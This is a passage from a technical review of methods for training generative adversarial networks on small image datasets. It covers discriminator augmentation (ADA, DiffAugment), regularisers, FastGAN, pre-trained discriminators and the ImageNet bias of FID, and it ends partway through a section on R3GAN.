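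Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on seven points arranged in a regular pattern. They drew a fixed set of random vectors and trained the GAN on those alone until each one produced one of the seven points. When the set was small, new random vectors produced a single blob covering all the points. With a larger set, the output became a ring, and it shrank to the seven points only when the set reached about 50,000 vectors. They extrapolated that copying 50,000 images would take on the order of 100 million vectors.

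If the seven-point result scaled in proportion, 1,000 faces would take about 2 million images and all 70,000 faces of FFHQ about 140 million. StyleGAN2's usual training run of 25 million images falls between the two. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that copying is common in small sets and rare in large ones, but seven points are very different from photographs, and the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

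Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, found that well-trained GANs cannot produce most of their training images. For each image x, they searched for the random vector z whose output G(z) was closest to x, starting from several random points and adjusting z step by step. When x was itself a generated image, the search recovered it almost perfectly. When x was a training photograph, the best match was usually a realistic picture of something else, such as a different bird, and the error was about ten times as large. One of the GANs was StyleGAN-XL, which has an excellent FID of 1.94 on ImageNet.

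The search might have missed a suitable vector, but it succeeded on generated images, so that probably doesn't explain most of the difference. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons reconstructed many photographs of sports cars about as well as photographs of herons, keeping the background but leaving out the car. This is another sign that such a GAN fits its class loosely.

A person can usually redraw a letter they have just seen. After training on 1.28 million photographs, StyleGAN-XL could not reproduce most of them from any input, although it could generate any number of convincing images of birds.

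## Altering the images the discriminator sees

A discriminator that memorises a small collection of images soon stops giving the generator useful feedback. Image classifiers also memorise small collections, and the standard remedy is augmentation. The training program randomly shifts, turns or recolours each photograph every time it shows it to the network, so the network hardly ever receives the same pixels twice. Augmentation helps a classifier recognise a tilted cat, but a GAN trained this way learns to generate tilted cats. In 2020 four research groups independently found a way around this problem. The most thorough account comes from Karras and colleagues, whose experiment with progressively smaller sets of faces had shown how the discriminator overfits.

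### Where to alter the images

The generator learns to match whatever the training program presents as real. If a tenth of the "real" faces are upside down, a tenth of the generated ones should be too. When an alteration made during training turns up in the generated images, researchers say it leaks.

Zhao and colleagues measured the damage by training BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10 with three kinds of alteration. They shifted pictures by up to an eighth of their width or height, blanked out a random square half as wide as the picture (cutout), and changed brightness, contrast and saturation. The discriminator scores images twice in each training cycle, once to update its own weights and once to update the generator's, so the images can be altered in several places. The table gives the FID for each choice.

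| Images altered | Shifts | Shifts and cutout | Shifts, cutout and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.59 | 9.59 | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 | 37.95 | 49.38 |
| Real and generated, in the discriminator's update only | 100.13 | 114.14 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated, in both updates | 9.04 | 8.70 | 8.59 |

When only the real images were altered, the generator copied the alterations, producing pictures with blank borders, square holes and unnatural colours. Altering both real and generated images, but only when updating the discriminator, was much worse. The discriminator became more than 90 per cent accurate on altered images, but it had never trained on unaltered generated images and recognised fewer than 10 per cent of them as fake. The generator's updates used those unaltered images, so the discriminator classified almost anything the generator made as real.

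The method that worked also alters the generated images during the generator's update. The generator learns from how the discriminator's score depends on each pixel it generates. Because the discriminator now scores the altered image, the program must be able to calculate how each pixel of that image depends on the pixels of the original. Alterations that allow this calculation are called differentiable, which is why Zhao and colleagues named their method DiffAugment.

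### When an alteration can be undone

With this method the discriminator rarely sees an unaltered image, real or generated, so the generator might not learn to make unaltered ones. Karras and colleagues compare this to putting distorting goggles on the discriminator. The generator has to make images that look like the real ones through the goggles, but a different set of images might look the same through them.

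Call the distribution of real images y, the distribution of generated images x, and the effect of the alteration on a whole distribution T. Training pushes the generator towards

$$T x = T y$$

The method is safe if Tx = Ty only when x = y. If Tx = Ty for some x that differs from y, then T(x − y) = 0, so T erases the difference between the two distributions, and nothing can recover it afterwards. An alteration that erases no differences is invertible, so it does not leak.

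An alteration only has to be invertible for the distribution of images as a whole. For example, turning a random 90 per cent of images completely black destroys those images, but we can still recover the original distribution by ignoring the black ones.

Rotation shows how often images can be altered before information is lost. Suppose the program turns an image, with probability p, to one of four orientations chosen at random, including the original, and otherwise leaves it alone. If all the real faces are upright, a share of 1 − 3p/4 stays upright, and each of the other three orientations has a share of p/4. At p = 0.8, 40 per cent are upright and 20 per cent are in each of the other orientations, so upright faces are still the most common. At p = 1, each orientation has 25 per cent, and the discriminator can no longer tell from the images which way up faces should be.

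The same calculation works for any generator. If a share s of its images has a particular orientation before the alteration, the share afterwards is

$$(1-p)\,s+\frac{p}{4}$$

Two collections match after the alteration only if (1 − p)s is the same for both, which for any p below 1 means that s is the same. At p = 0.8, a generator that made half of its faces upside down would show the discriminator 30 per cent upright and 30 per cent upside down, and the discriminator could detect the error.

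The formula also shows why values of p just below 1 cause trouble. The alteration shrinks every difference in orientation by a factor of 1 − p. When all the real faces are upright, the gap between upright and sideways is 100 percentage points before the alteration, 20 points afterwards at p = 0.8, and 5 points at p = 0.95. In theory a 5-point gap is enough, but a real discriminator with limited data may not detect it. Karras and colleagues trained networks at many values of p and found that the generated images were always the right way up when p was below about 0.85. When p was close to 1, the images ended up in a random orientation. At values in between, they sometimes started in the wrong orientation and then partly returned to the right one. A series of colour changes behaved in the same way, and the researchers took 0.8 as the practical limit. Enlarging or shrinking images by a random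 factor was safe at every p, because the factors cluster around 1 and the original size still stands out.

Some leaks depend on the dataset. Suppose the program turns half of the images by 90 degrees and leaves the rest alone. This does no harm with upright faces, but in a collection where all four orientations are equally common, such as photographs taken through a microscope, a generator could make only upright and upside-down images and rely on the alteration to supply the sideways ones. Karras and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing equally among all four orientations whenever they applied the rotation step, and by skipping that step some of the time. They also proved that a fixed sequence of safe alterations is itself safe, which allowed them to combine many alterations.

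### Adaptive discriminator augmentation

Karras and colleagues named their method adaptive discriminator augmentation, or ADA. They began with 18 transformations: seven that move, turn, mirror or stretch the picture, five that change its colours, four that strengthen or weaken detail at a given scale, and two that add noise or blank out a rectangle. In trials with 2,000 faces, nearly all of the benefit came from moving and stretching. Colour changes helped a little, and the other six transformations were not much use, so the final version has only the twelve geometric and colour ones. It works as follows:

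1. Every image, real or generated, goes through the twelve transformations in a fixed order before it reaches the discriminator. The program applies each one with probability p and otherwise skips it. All twelve share the same p, and the generator's update uses it too.
2. Training starts with p = 0, so at first the discriminator sees unaltered images.
3. After every four batches, or 256 real images, the program calculates r_t, the measure of overfitting that needs only the training images.
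4. If r_t is above 0.6, the discriminator is too sure of the training images, and the program raises p by a small fixed amount. If r_t is below 0.6, the program lowers p by the same amount, though never below 0. Going from 0 to 1 takes at least 500,000 images, which makes each step about 0.0005.

Even when p is small, most images are altered, because each of the twelve transformations has its own chance of being applied. At p = 0.2, only about 7 per cent of images undergo none of them.

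The adjustment matters because the best p changes during training. Karras and colleagues searched for the best fixed value and found that it was too strong at the start, when the discriminator had not begun to overfit, and too weak at the end. ADA did better than the best fixed value at every dataset size they compared.

However, nothing in the procedure keeps p below the practical limit of 0.8. With 2,000 faces, p rose so high that by the end the program was altering images almost all the time, and FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues concluded that their transformations weren't powerful enough for so few images.

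### How many images augmentation is worth

With ADA, training on faces no longer collapsed at any dataset size Karras and colleagues tried. Zhao and colleagues compared ADA with their own method, which uses the three kinds of alteration at a fixed strength. The table gives FIDs for StyleGAN2.

| Training images | Faces, no augmentation | Faces, DiffAugment | Faces, ADA | Cats, no augmentation | Cats, DiffAugment | Cats, ADA |
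|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 5.46 | 10.12 | 9.68 | 10.50 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 7.86 | 8.13 | 17.93 | 12.07 | 13.13 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.45 | 10.96 | 34.69 | 16.11 | 16.95 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 25.66 | 21.29 | 182.85 | 42.26 | 43.25 |

The two methods work about equally well, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from altering both real and generated images in both the discriminator and generator updates, and that the exact list of transformations and the adaptive control matter less.

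The table also gives a rough estimate of how much data augmentation saves. With ADA, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 21.29 on 1,000 faces, and without augmentation it needed between 5,000 and 10,000 faces to do as well. With 10,000 faces, augmentation was worth less than a threefold increase in data, and with 1,000 cats, less than a fivefold one. Karras and colleagues write that ADA often matches StyleGAN2 with ten times fewer images, which is at the upper end of what these figures support. Much of the remaining gap between the 100,000 or more images used for a high-quality GAN and the few thousand used with ADA comes from accepting a worse FID, since StyleGAN2 scores below 4 with all 70,000 faces.

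The gains were larger on some small collections. MetFaces has 1,336 faces from works of art in New York's Metropolitan Museum, and ADA lowered its FID from 57.26 to 18.22. On BreCaHAD, which contains microscope images of breast cancer tissue, FID fell from 97.72 to 15.71. FID is biased, and therefore unreliable, with so few images, but KID, which lacks that bias, improved even more, by a factor of 15 on the faces and 31 on the tissue. The 1,944 tissue images are overlapping crops from 162 larger pictures, so there are well under 1,944 independent examples.

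With about 5,000 images, ADA's benefit depended on what the images showed. It lowered the FID from 19.37 to 7.40 for dog faces, but only from 3.48 to 3.05 for wild animal faces. Dogs vary a lot between breeds, which may be why 5,000 images were too few, but Karras and colleagues did not test this.

Stronger alterations also slow training down. With 140,000 faces, where the discriminator already had enough images, augmentation only did harm.

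The number of images alone doesn't determine when this point comes. Zhao and colleagues trained BigGAN on ImageNet, which has nine times as many images as that set of faces, and DiffAugment still improved its FID from 7.62 to 6.80. With half of ImageNet the FID went from 9.64 to 8.88, and with a quarter from 25.37 to 13.28. ImageNet is spread over 1,000 categories, and BigGAN's discriminator memorises its training images even on the full dataset. A quarter of ImageNet is about 320 images per category, roughly as many as in some of the smallest single-class experiments, though the discriminator also trains on about 320,000 images from the other categories.

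### One hundred images

DiffAugment also made it possible to train a GAN from random weights on 100 images. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 pictures each of Barack Obama, pandas, and an internet celebrity known as Grumpy Cat, and also used sets of 160 cat faces and 389 dog faces. DiffAugment lowered FID by about 40 to 65 per cent on all five sets, for example from 80.20 to 46.87 for Obama and from 34.27 to 12.06 for the pandas. On every set except Obama, the result was better than that of several GANs that had first trained on 70,000 human faces.

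There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The first three sets are much narrower than "faces" or "cats", and two of them show a single individual, so a generator has far less variety to reproduce. The FIDs also compare generated images with the training images themselves, because no larger collection exists, so a generator could score well by copying. Zhao and colleagues checked for copying by comparing generated images with the closest training images, and by moving gradually from one random input to another to see whether the output changed smoothly or jumped between memorised pictures. The output changed smoothly, which they took as a sign of little overfitting.

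De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) report in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that GANs trained from random weights on fewer than 100 images overfit drastically and lose most of the variety in their output, even with augmentation that adapts during training.

### Asking the discriminator for consistent scores

An older method shows the discriminator both unaltered and altered images. *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds a penalty to the discriminator's objective whenever a real image and an altered copy of it get different scores. The penalty is meant to make the discriminator ignore small shifts and base its scores on content.

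The original version applied the penalty only to real images, and it leaked. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Consistency Regularization for GANs*, used cutout squares of different sizes on CIFAR-10's pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, and counted how many of 600 generated images contained a visible hole. With 8-pixel squares 7 per cent did, and with 32-pixel squares 66 per cent did. Their solution, balanced consistency regularisation, adds the same penalty for generated images:

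$$\lambda_{\text{real}}\,(D(x)-D(T(x)))^2+\lambda_{\text{fake}}\,(D(G(z))-D(T(G(z))))^2$$

Here T is the alteration, and the two λ values set the strengths of the two penalties. When the strengths were equal, only about 1 per cent of the generated images had holes, whatever the size of the square.

Karras and colleagues found that balanced consistency regularisation also leaks. They trained with it on 5,000 FFHQ faces, altering the images with small shifts, then averaged 10,000 generated faces. FFHQ's faces are aligned, so the average of the real ones shows clear features. The average of the generated faces was badly blurred because their positions varied. With ADA, the average matched the real one.

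The two findings are compatible. A black square is easy to spot in a single picture, but a face a few pixels off-centre looks normal, and the shift shows up only when many images are averaged. Zhao, Singh and colleagues had warned that leaks from less visible alterations would be hard to confirm. Karras and colleagues explain that training a discriminator to ignore an alteration, such as a shift, gives the generator no reason to keep that alteration out of its images.

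Leaks of this kind are sometimes harmless, for example when mirrored faces are acceptable. Karras and colleagues also found that balanced consistency regularisation was highly effective when the shortage of images was not too severe, and that combining it with ADA gave most of the benefit of both. The older form of consistency regularisation, which covers only real images, helps little with small sets. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it lowered BigGAN's FID from 39.78 to 37.45, while DiffAugment lowered it to 22.40.

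### Calling generated images real

Jiang and colleagues' method, adaptive pseudo augmentation, changes labels instead of altering images. The training program replaces some of the real images in the discriminator's update with generated ones and labels them "real". It does this with a probability p that it adjusts as ADA does, usually with the same target of 0.6 for r_t.

Feeding the discriminator false labels sounds harmful, but Jiang and colleagues show that the ideal outcome does not change. If α is the average share of false labels over the whole run, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

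$$D^*=\frac{m}{m+p_g},\qquad m=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{data}}+\alpha\,p_g$$

where p_data and p_g are again the densities of real and generated images at x, and m is the density of everything labelled "real". When p_data and p_g are equal the score is ½, as in an ordinary GAN, and the generator still does best by matching the real images exactly. The difference appears for an image that only the generator makes, where p_data is 0. An ordinary ideal discriminator gives it a score of 0. With false labels the score becomes α/(1 + α), or one third if α is 0.5. The discriminator can no longer be certain that any image is generated, so its raw scores cannot run off towards minus infinity.

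The table gives the FIDs that Jiang and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 trained with several methods, including the LeCam regulariser, which changes neither the images nor their labels.

| Method | 5,000 human faces | 5,153 cat faces | All 70,000 human faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 alone | 37.83 | 7.74 | 3.86 |
| LeCam regulariser | 35.15 | 6.70 | 3.93 |
| Pseudo augmentation | 13.25 | 4.88 | 3.68 |
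| ADA | 11.41 | 6.05 | 4.02 |
| ADA and pseudo augmentation | 8.38 | 4.38 | 3.81 |

Pseudo augmentation did nearly as well as ADA on human faces and better on cats, which is surprising because the method adds no new information about the class. Most of the damage from a small dataset must therefore come from an overconfident discriminator and not directly from the missing images. Pseudo augmentation adds about 1 per cent to the training time, compared with 12 per cent for ADA.

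It did much worse with 1,000 faces, where its FID was 45.19 (lower is better). That is about half the FID of StyleGAN2 alone in the same experiments, but about twice the FID that Zhao and colleagues listed for ADA. The comparison with ADA is only approximate because laboratories report different baselines. Three of them reported FIDs of 62, 72 and 86 for the same GAN trained on the same number of faces without augmentation.

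### Holding the scores together

The LeCam regulariser acts directly on the symptom of overfitting, the widening gap between the scores of real and generated images. Tseng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, keep two running averages of the discriminator's recent scores, α_R for real images and α_F for generated ones. They then add this penalty to the discriminator's objective, multiplied by a small weight:

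$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(D(x)-\alpha_F)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[(D(G(z))-\alpha_R)^2\right]$$

The penalty pulls the score of each real image towards the average for generated images, and the score of each generated image towards the average for real ones. If real images average +2 and generated images average −2, a real image that scores +3 adds (3 + 2)² = 25 to the penalty, while one that scores +1 adds only 9. The discriminator can still separate the two groups, but the penalty grows as the gap between them widens. If the penalty's weight is too large, it dominates the objective. On a fifth of CIFAR-10, weights above 0.5 made FID worse.

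Tseng and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that, for one kind of GAN loss and a simplified penalty with a single average, the generator minimises the LeCam divergence. This never exceeds 2, so a few images that are common in one set and missing from the other cannot dominate it. The argument is not very strong, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the original GAN is bounded too, and they cite a result that it always lies between a quarter and a half of the LeCam divergence. The proof also doesn't cover their experiments, which used two averages and other losses.

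The penalty's measured benefit depends on the GAN. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, it lowered BigGAN's FID from 48.08 to 35.23. On 1,000 faces, it lowered StyleGAN2's FID only from 72.07 to 63.16, while ADA reached 23.27. StyleGAN2 already penalizes abrupt changes in the discriminator's score. Tseng and colleagues noticed that their penalty also limits these changes, so the effects of the two penalties may partly overlap.

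LeCam is more useful when added to augmentation. On a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128 images per category, DiffAugment alone gave BigGAN an FID of 37.71, and adding the LeCam penalty lowered it to 24.38. Combining LeCam with ADA slightly improved the FID on 1,000 faces, to 21.70.

Later methods build on the same idea. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues describe DigGAN (2022), which penalises a growing difference between the discriminator's gradients on real and generated images, and CHAIN (2024), which changes how the discriminator rescales its internal values. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) introduces a new way of altering the training data. The methods of 2020 and 2021 are still a common starting point. For example, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses BigGAN with LeCam and DiffAugment as its baseline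 and adds a regulariser to improve quality and diversity.

### What an alteration can and cannot supply

With 1,000 faces, FID does not distinguish ADA from a generator that only copies its training photographs, so it stops being informative at about the dataset size where augmentation matters most. The drop in FID from 62 to 21 is still good evidence that ADA prevents collapse, because a collapsed GAN scores far worse than either ADA or the copying generator. It is weak evidence about how much of the variety of faces the generator covers.

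Li, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation*, describe two sources of error in a GAN. The data gap is the distance between the training images and the whole class. The empirical gap is the distance between the training images and what the GAN produces. The GAN's total error is at most their sum. The choice of training images fixes the data gap before training starts, so better training can reduce only the empirical gap.

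ADA, DiffAugment, pseudo augmentation and LeCam mainly reduce the empirical gap. They make it harder for the discriminator to rely on exact pixels, or make it less confident when it does memorise. If an alteration does not leak into the generated images, it doesn't have to produce valid members of the class. For example, ADA turns faces upside down during training, but the generator does not learn to produce upside-down faces.

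Altering the training images can also reduce the data gap, but only if somebody knows that the altered images still belong to the class. A mirrored face is still a face, and Karras and colleagues found that adding mirror images to the training set helped StyleGAN2 almost as much as doubling the number of photographs. Mirroring would be a mistake with handwritten letters, because a mirrored "b" is a "d". The person who sets up the training supplies this knowledge, so it is not included in the GAN's count of new-class examples or background data. An adult copying an unfamiliar letter has the same kind of knowledge from years of reading.

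Such rules can only vary the training images in ways that someone has specified. If none of the 1,000 people in a set of photographs wears a hat, shifting, turning and recolouring the photographs will not add one. Pseudo augmentation has the same limit, because its extra "real" images come from a generator trained on photographs of only those 1,000 people. Jiang and colleagues attribute their weaker results with very few images to the dataset's lack of diversity. Karras and colleagues write that augmentation is no substitute for real data, and advise collecting a large, high-quality set first and using augmentation only to fill the gaps.

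## Training on a hundred images: smaller networks and pre-trained discriminators

Augmentation slows the discriminator's memorisation, but the discriminator still has to learn what matters in an image from only a few pictures. Some researchers have therefore given it a second task that it cannot do by remembering a few details. Others have had it judge images using features from a network already trained on a million or more photographs.

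### FastGAN

*Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-fidelity Few-shot Image Synthesis* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced FastGAN, which was designed to train from random weights on about 100 images with a single graphics card. The researchers had artists in mind, and cite a study in which most artists wanted to train on fewer than 100 pictures.

A generator builds a picture in stages, starting from a tiny grid and repeatedly doubling its width and height. At each stage it holds many grids, called channels, that record where different features appear. FastGAN has only one convolution (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole grid) per stage, and only three channels at 512 pixels and above. For images 1,024 pixels wide, it has 47 million weights and needs 10 gigabytes of memory, while StyleGAN2 has 109 million weights and needs 36 gigabytes.

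Deep generators train slowly because the gradient has to travel back through every layer. FastGAN adds a shortcut called skip-layer excitation, which links an early stage to a much later one:

1. It takes the channels of an early stage, for example 8 × 8 grids, and averages them down to 4 × 4.
2. One convolution reduces each grid to a single number. A second turns these into as many numbers as the later stage, for example 128 × 128, has channels.
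3. A sigmoid squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Each number multiplies one whole channel of the later stage, strengthening or weakening that feature across the picture.

The usual shortcut adds two sets of grids together, so they must be the same size. Multiplying grids by single numbers avoids this restriction and takes almost no computation.

The discriminator's second task is to keep enough information about each real image for a small extra network, a decoder, to redraw it. One decoder redraws the whole image from the discriminator's 8 × 8 grids, and another redraws a randomly cropped part from its 16 × 16 grids. The program adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

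$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\lVert R(f(x))-x'\rVert\,\right]$$

Here f(x) is the discriminator's features for a real image x, R is the decoder, and x′ is a shrunken or cropped copy of x. A discriminator that recognized real images by only one corner of the background would do badly on this term, because the decoder could not reconstruct the rest of the image.

Liu and colleagues measured how much image information an ordinary discriminator keeps by freezing trained discriminators and training new decoders to reconstruct images from their features. The reconstruction error, on a scale that approximates how different two images look to people, was 2.29 for an untrained discriminator with random weights, 2.43 for a StyleGAN2 discriminator trained on all 70,000 faces, and 3.18 for one trained on 1,000. GAN training had made the discriminator discard information, and it discarded more when trained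 on fewer faces. In Liu and colleagues' own small GAN, also training the discriminator on reconstruction lowered the error on 1,000 faces from 2.42 to 1.08, which is expected because that task directly trains it to keep the information needed to reconstruct images.

The redrawing task matters more than the network's small size, which mainly saves time and memory. On 160 cat faces, a plain GAN of similar size scored an FID of 150.3. Adding skip-layer excitation lowered this to 73.0, adding only the redrawing task lowered it to 36.7, and adding both lowered it to 35.1. This agrees with the finding by Karras and colleagues that shrinking a discriminator does not stop it from overfitting.

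The table compares FastGAN with StyleGAN2, both trained with augmentation. The images in the first four sets are 256 pixels wide, and StyleGAN2 trained on them for 20 hours and FastGAN for 5. The images in the other sets are 1,024 pixels wide, and StyleGAN2 trained for 24 hours and FastGAN for 8.

| Training set | Images | FID, StyleGAN2 | FID, FastGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 389 | 58.85 | 50.66 |
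| Cat faces | 160 | 42.44 | 35.11 |
| Barack Obama | 100 | 46.87 | 41.05 |
| Pandas | 100 | 12.06 | 10.03 |
| Paintings | 1,000 | 74.56 | 45.08 |
| Human faces | 1,000 | 25.66 | 24.45 |
| Pokémon | 800 | 190.23 | 57.19 |
| Skulls | 100 | 127.98 | 130.05 |
| Shells | 60 | 241.37 | 155.47 |

FastGAN had the best FID on 10 of the 12 datasets that Liu and colleagues tested. On the other two, Obama and skulls, a StyleGAN2 pre-trained on 70,000 faces had the best FID.

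FastGAN's larger gains over StyleGAN2 at 1,024 pixels are partly due to the limited computing power StyleGAN2 was given. Liu and colleagues used a version with half the usual number of weights and trained it for one day on one graphics card. When they trained the full version on paintings for about five days, its FID was 70.02 with 2,000 images and 41.23 with 10,000, while FastGAN's fell only from 44.57 to 42.53. On 10,000 faces, StyleGAN2 did much better, with an FID of 7.86 against FastGAN's 16.45. FastGAN therefore works well with a few hundred images but gains little from more.

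A GAN can also get a good FID on 100 images by copying them, so Liu and colleagues measured how far each generated face was from the most similar of the 1,000 training faces. The average distance was 0.59, more than the 0.53 between a real face and a flipped and cropped copy of itself. The typical output is therefore not a copy, although a few of the 100 samples measured could be.

### Judging images through a trained network

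FastGAN uses no data beyond its training images. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) instead used a classifier already trained on ImageNet's photographs. Their Projected GAN passes real and generated images through this classifier before they reach the discriminator. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so training on a small dataset cannot degrade them.

The program takes the classifier's features at four depths, from fine detail to general content, and gives each set to its own small discriminator. The four discriminators train as usual, and the generator learns from all of them:

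$$\min_{G}\max_{\{D_l\}}\sum_{l}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_l(P_l(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D_l(P_l(G(z))))]\Big)$$

P_l(x) stands for the features of image x at depth l, and D_l for the discriminator at that depth.

On photographs of churches, discriminators on the two shallowest layers of the pre-trained network cut FID to 0.53 times that of a GAN whose discriminator took pixels as input. Adding discriminators on the two deeper layers raised it to 1.15 times. Sauer and colleagues suspected that a discriminator can beat the generator using only a few prominent deep features. They therefore mixed the features within and between depths, using fixed random filters. With this mixing, all four discriminators together reached 0.24 times the pixel-based GAN's FID.

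Sauer and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, the generator matches the real images as measured by these features. The proof doesn't cover anything the features leave out, a limitation similar to the problem with augmentations that cannot be undone.

On five small datasets, Projected GAN had a lower FID than both ADA and FastGAN. With 1,000 paintings it scored 27.96, compared with 43.07 for ADA and 44.02 for FastGAN. It also trained much faster on church photographs, where it beat StyleGAN2's best FID in less than three hours, while StyleGAN2 had taken five days. Its discriminator had processed 1.1 million real images by then, compared with 88 million for StyleGAN2.

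*Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* presents a similar method, Vision-aided GAN, which keeps the ordinary discriminator and adds up to three frozen networks, each with a small trainable part on top that scores images. The method picks these networks from a bank of eight, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and others trained to detect objects or label the parts of a face. It trains a simple classifier on each network's features to separate real images from generated ones, then tests the classifier on held-back images. It adds the network with the most accurate classifier first, because that network's features reveal the most about what the generator still gets wrong.

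The next table gives FIDs for StyleGAN2 with ADA, before and after the addition of three such networks.

| Training images | Faces, ADA | Faces, with three networks | Cats, ADA | Cats, with three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.57 | 10.58 | 41.14 | 12.19 |
| 2,000 | 16.06 | 8.18 | 23.32 | 11.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 5.90 | 13.25 | 6.86 |

With 10,000 cat images, the FID equalled that of a StyleGAN2 trained on 1.6 million. With all 70,000 faces, the extra networks made almost no difference to FID (3.01 against 2.98). On other full collections, they lowered FID from 6.86 to 3.98 for cats, from 4.28 to 1.72 for churches and from 4.09 to 2.11 for horses.

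A control experiment indicates that the gain comes from what the networks had learned. On 1,000 faces, adding only CLIP gave an FID of 11.63, while adding a network of the same design with random weights gave 19.10, hardly better than ADA alone. The weights must also stay frozen. When the researchers let CLIP's weights change during training, FID rose to twice the baseline and they stopped the run.

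### Counting the borrowed images

All these methods have been tried on the same 389 dog faces, so each method's FID can be viewed with the background data it used. Where laboratories report different FIDs for a method, the table gives the range.

| Method | FID on 389 dog faces | Background data |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with DiffAugment | 58.85 to 60.50 | none |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA | 52.59 to 60.90 | none |
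| FastGAN | 50.66 to 62.11 | none |
| Vision-aided GAN | 32.56 | at least a million photographs for most of the networks, and 400 million captioned pictures for CLIP |
| Projected GAN | 17.88 | 1.28 million photographs |

The three methods without background data perform too similarly to rank, since results differ as much between laboratories as between methods. Most such comparisons are made by the designers of one of the methods compared. In 2025, De Mitri and colleagues still knew of no study that had analysed GAN architectures under limited data, so they set up a benchmark to do this.

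The two methods that use background data are clearly ahead. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds and roughly 150,000 photographs of dogs, so Projected GAN's discriminators used a network trained on nearly 400 dog photographs for each one in the new set. Dogs are a favourable case, but the method also had the best FID on Pokémon and paintings, which look little like ImageNet's photographs.

A frozen pre-trained network gives the discriminator some of the advantage of an adult copying an unfamiliar letter, because the discriminator needs the new images only to learn what this class looks like. The generator doesn't have this advantage because it still starts from random weights.

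The generated dogs also lack variety, despite the low FID. Sauer and colleagues reported precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. On the dogs, Projected GAN's precision was 0.998 and its recall 0.095. Almost every dog it made resembled a real one, but the generated dogs covered only about a tenth of the real ones. Recall was even lower for ADA (0.036) and FastGAN (0.015).

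### Does FID favour networks trained on ImageNet?

FID compares images using features from Inception, a network that was also trained on ImageNet. A generator that learns from an ImageNet classifier might therefore match those features without making better pictures. Sauer and colleagues avoided Inception for this reason, as did Vision-aided GAN, but a different classifier trained on the same photographs may have learned similar features.

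Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, tested how far FID can fall without any improvement in the images. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception classifies a portrait by whatever else is in it, such as a bow tie or a seat belt. In their first test, they selected images from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces so that each Inception category had as many generated images as real photographs. This lowered the FID from 5.30 to 4.70 without changing the generator.

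For a stronger test, they generated 250,000 images, weighted them to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 according to the weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and by 72 per cent on a set of varied scenes. A fall of that size would normally be a major advance, but they could see no clear improvement in the images. Those with high weights had visible flaws about as often as those with low ones. When they replaced Inception's features with CLIP's, which were not learned from ImageNet, the distance for faces fell by only 4 per cent.

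KID is no protection, because it uses the same features. It fell by 88 per cent on faces although nobody had optimised it.

The images in these tests were chosen deliberately, which GANs don't do. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a Projected GAN with a StyleGAN2 that had about the same FID and similar recall on faces. Projected GAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2 scored much better on the CLIP version of FID. The researchers concluded that some of Projected GAN's apparent advantage comes from reproducing ImageNet-like features.

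Sauer and colleagues had anticipated the objection and recalculated their results with CLIP's features. Projected GAN still came first on every dataset they rechecked, but by different margins. On the 70,000 faces, ADA's distance was 2.4 times Projected GAN's with Inception and 1.4 times with CLIP. The ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.7 on the 389 dogs and rose from 1.5 to 1.9 on the 1,000 paintings. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but most of the advantage on small datasets appears to be real.

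People also preferred Projected GAN's images to those of ADA and FastGAN overall. Sauer and colleagues showed 28 participants pairs of sheets, each with nine images, and asked which sheet looked more like the real pictures. Over ten datasets, Projected GAN won 25 per cent of the comparisons, ADA 15 per cent, FastGAN 6 per cent and real photographs the rest. On faces, however, ADA won 32 per cent and Projected GAN only 5 per cent, although Projected GAN's FID was less than half of ADA's. Some of Projected GAN's faces had wrong proportions, and some of its animals were heads floating on a blurred background.

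Vision-aided GAN shows a milder version of the same mismatch. Its developers trained their method and ADA on 1,000 pictures each, then had 50 people per dataset choose the more realistic of two images, one from each method. People chose the new method's image 63.5 per cent of the time for cats but only 53.8 per cent for faces, even though FID for faces had fallen by nearly half.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for following a single training run or comparing small changes to one design. The risk is in comparing very different designs, and they advise using features from another source to check any gain from ImageNet training.

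### R3GAN and the embryo images

More recent work has returned to the GAN itself. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argue that GANs need so many special tricks because their usual loss function is badly behaved. With an ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past the line that separates "generated" from "real", even if they are all of one kind. R3GAN's loss compares each generated image with a real one:

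$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[-\log\left(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\right)\right]$$

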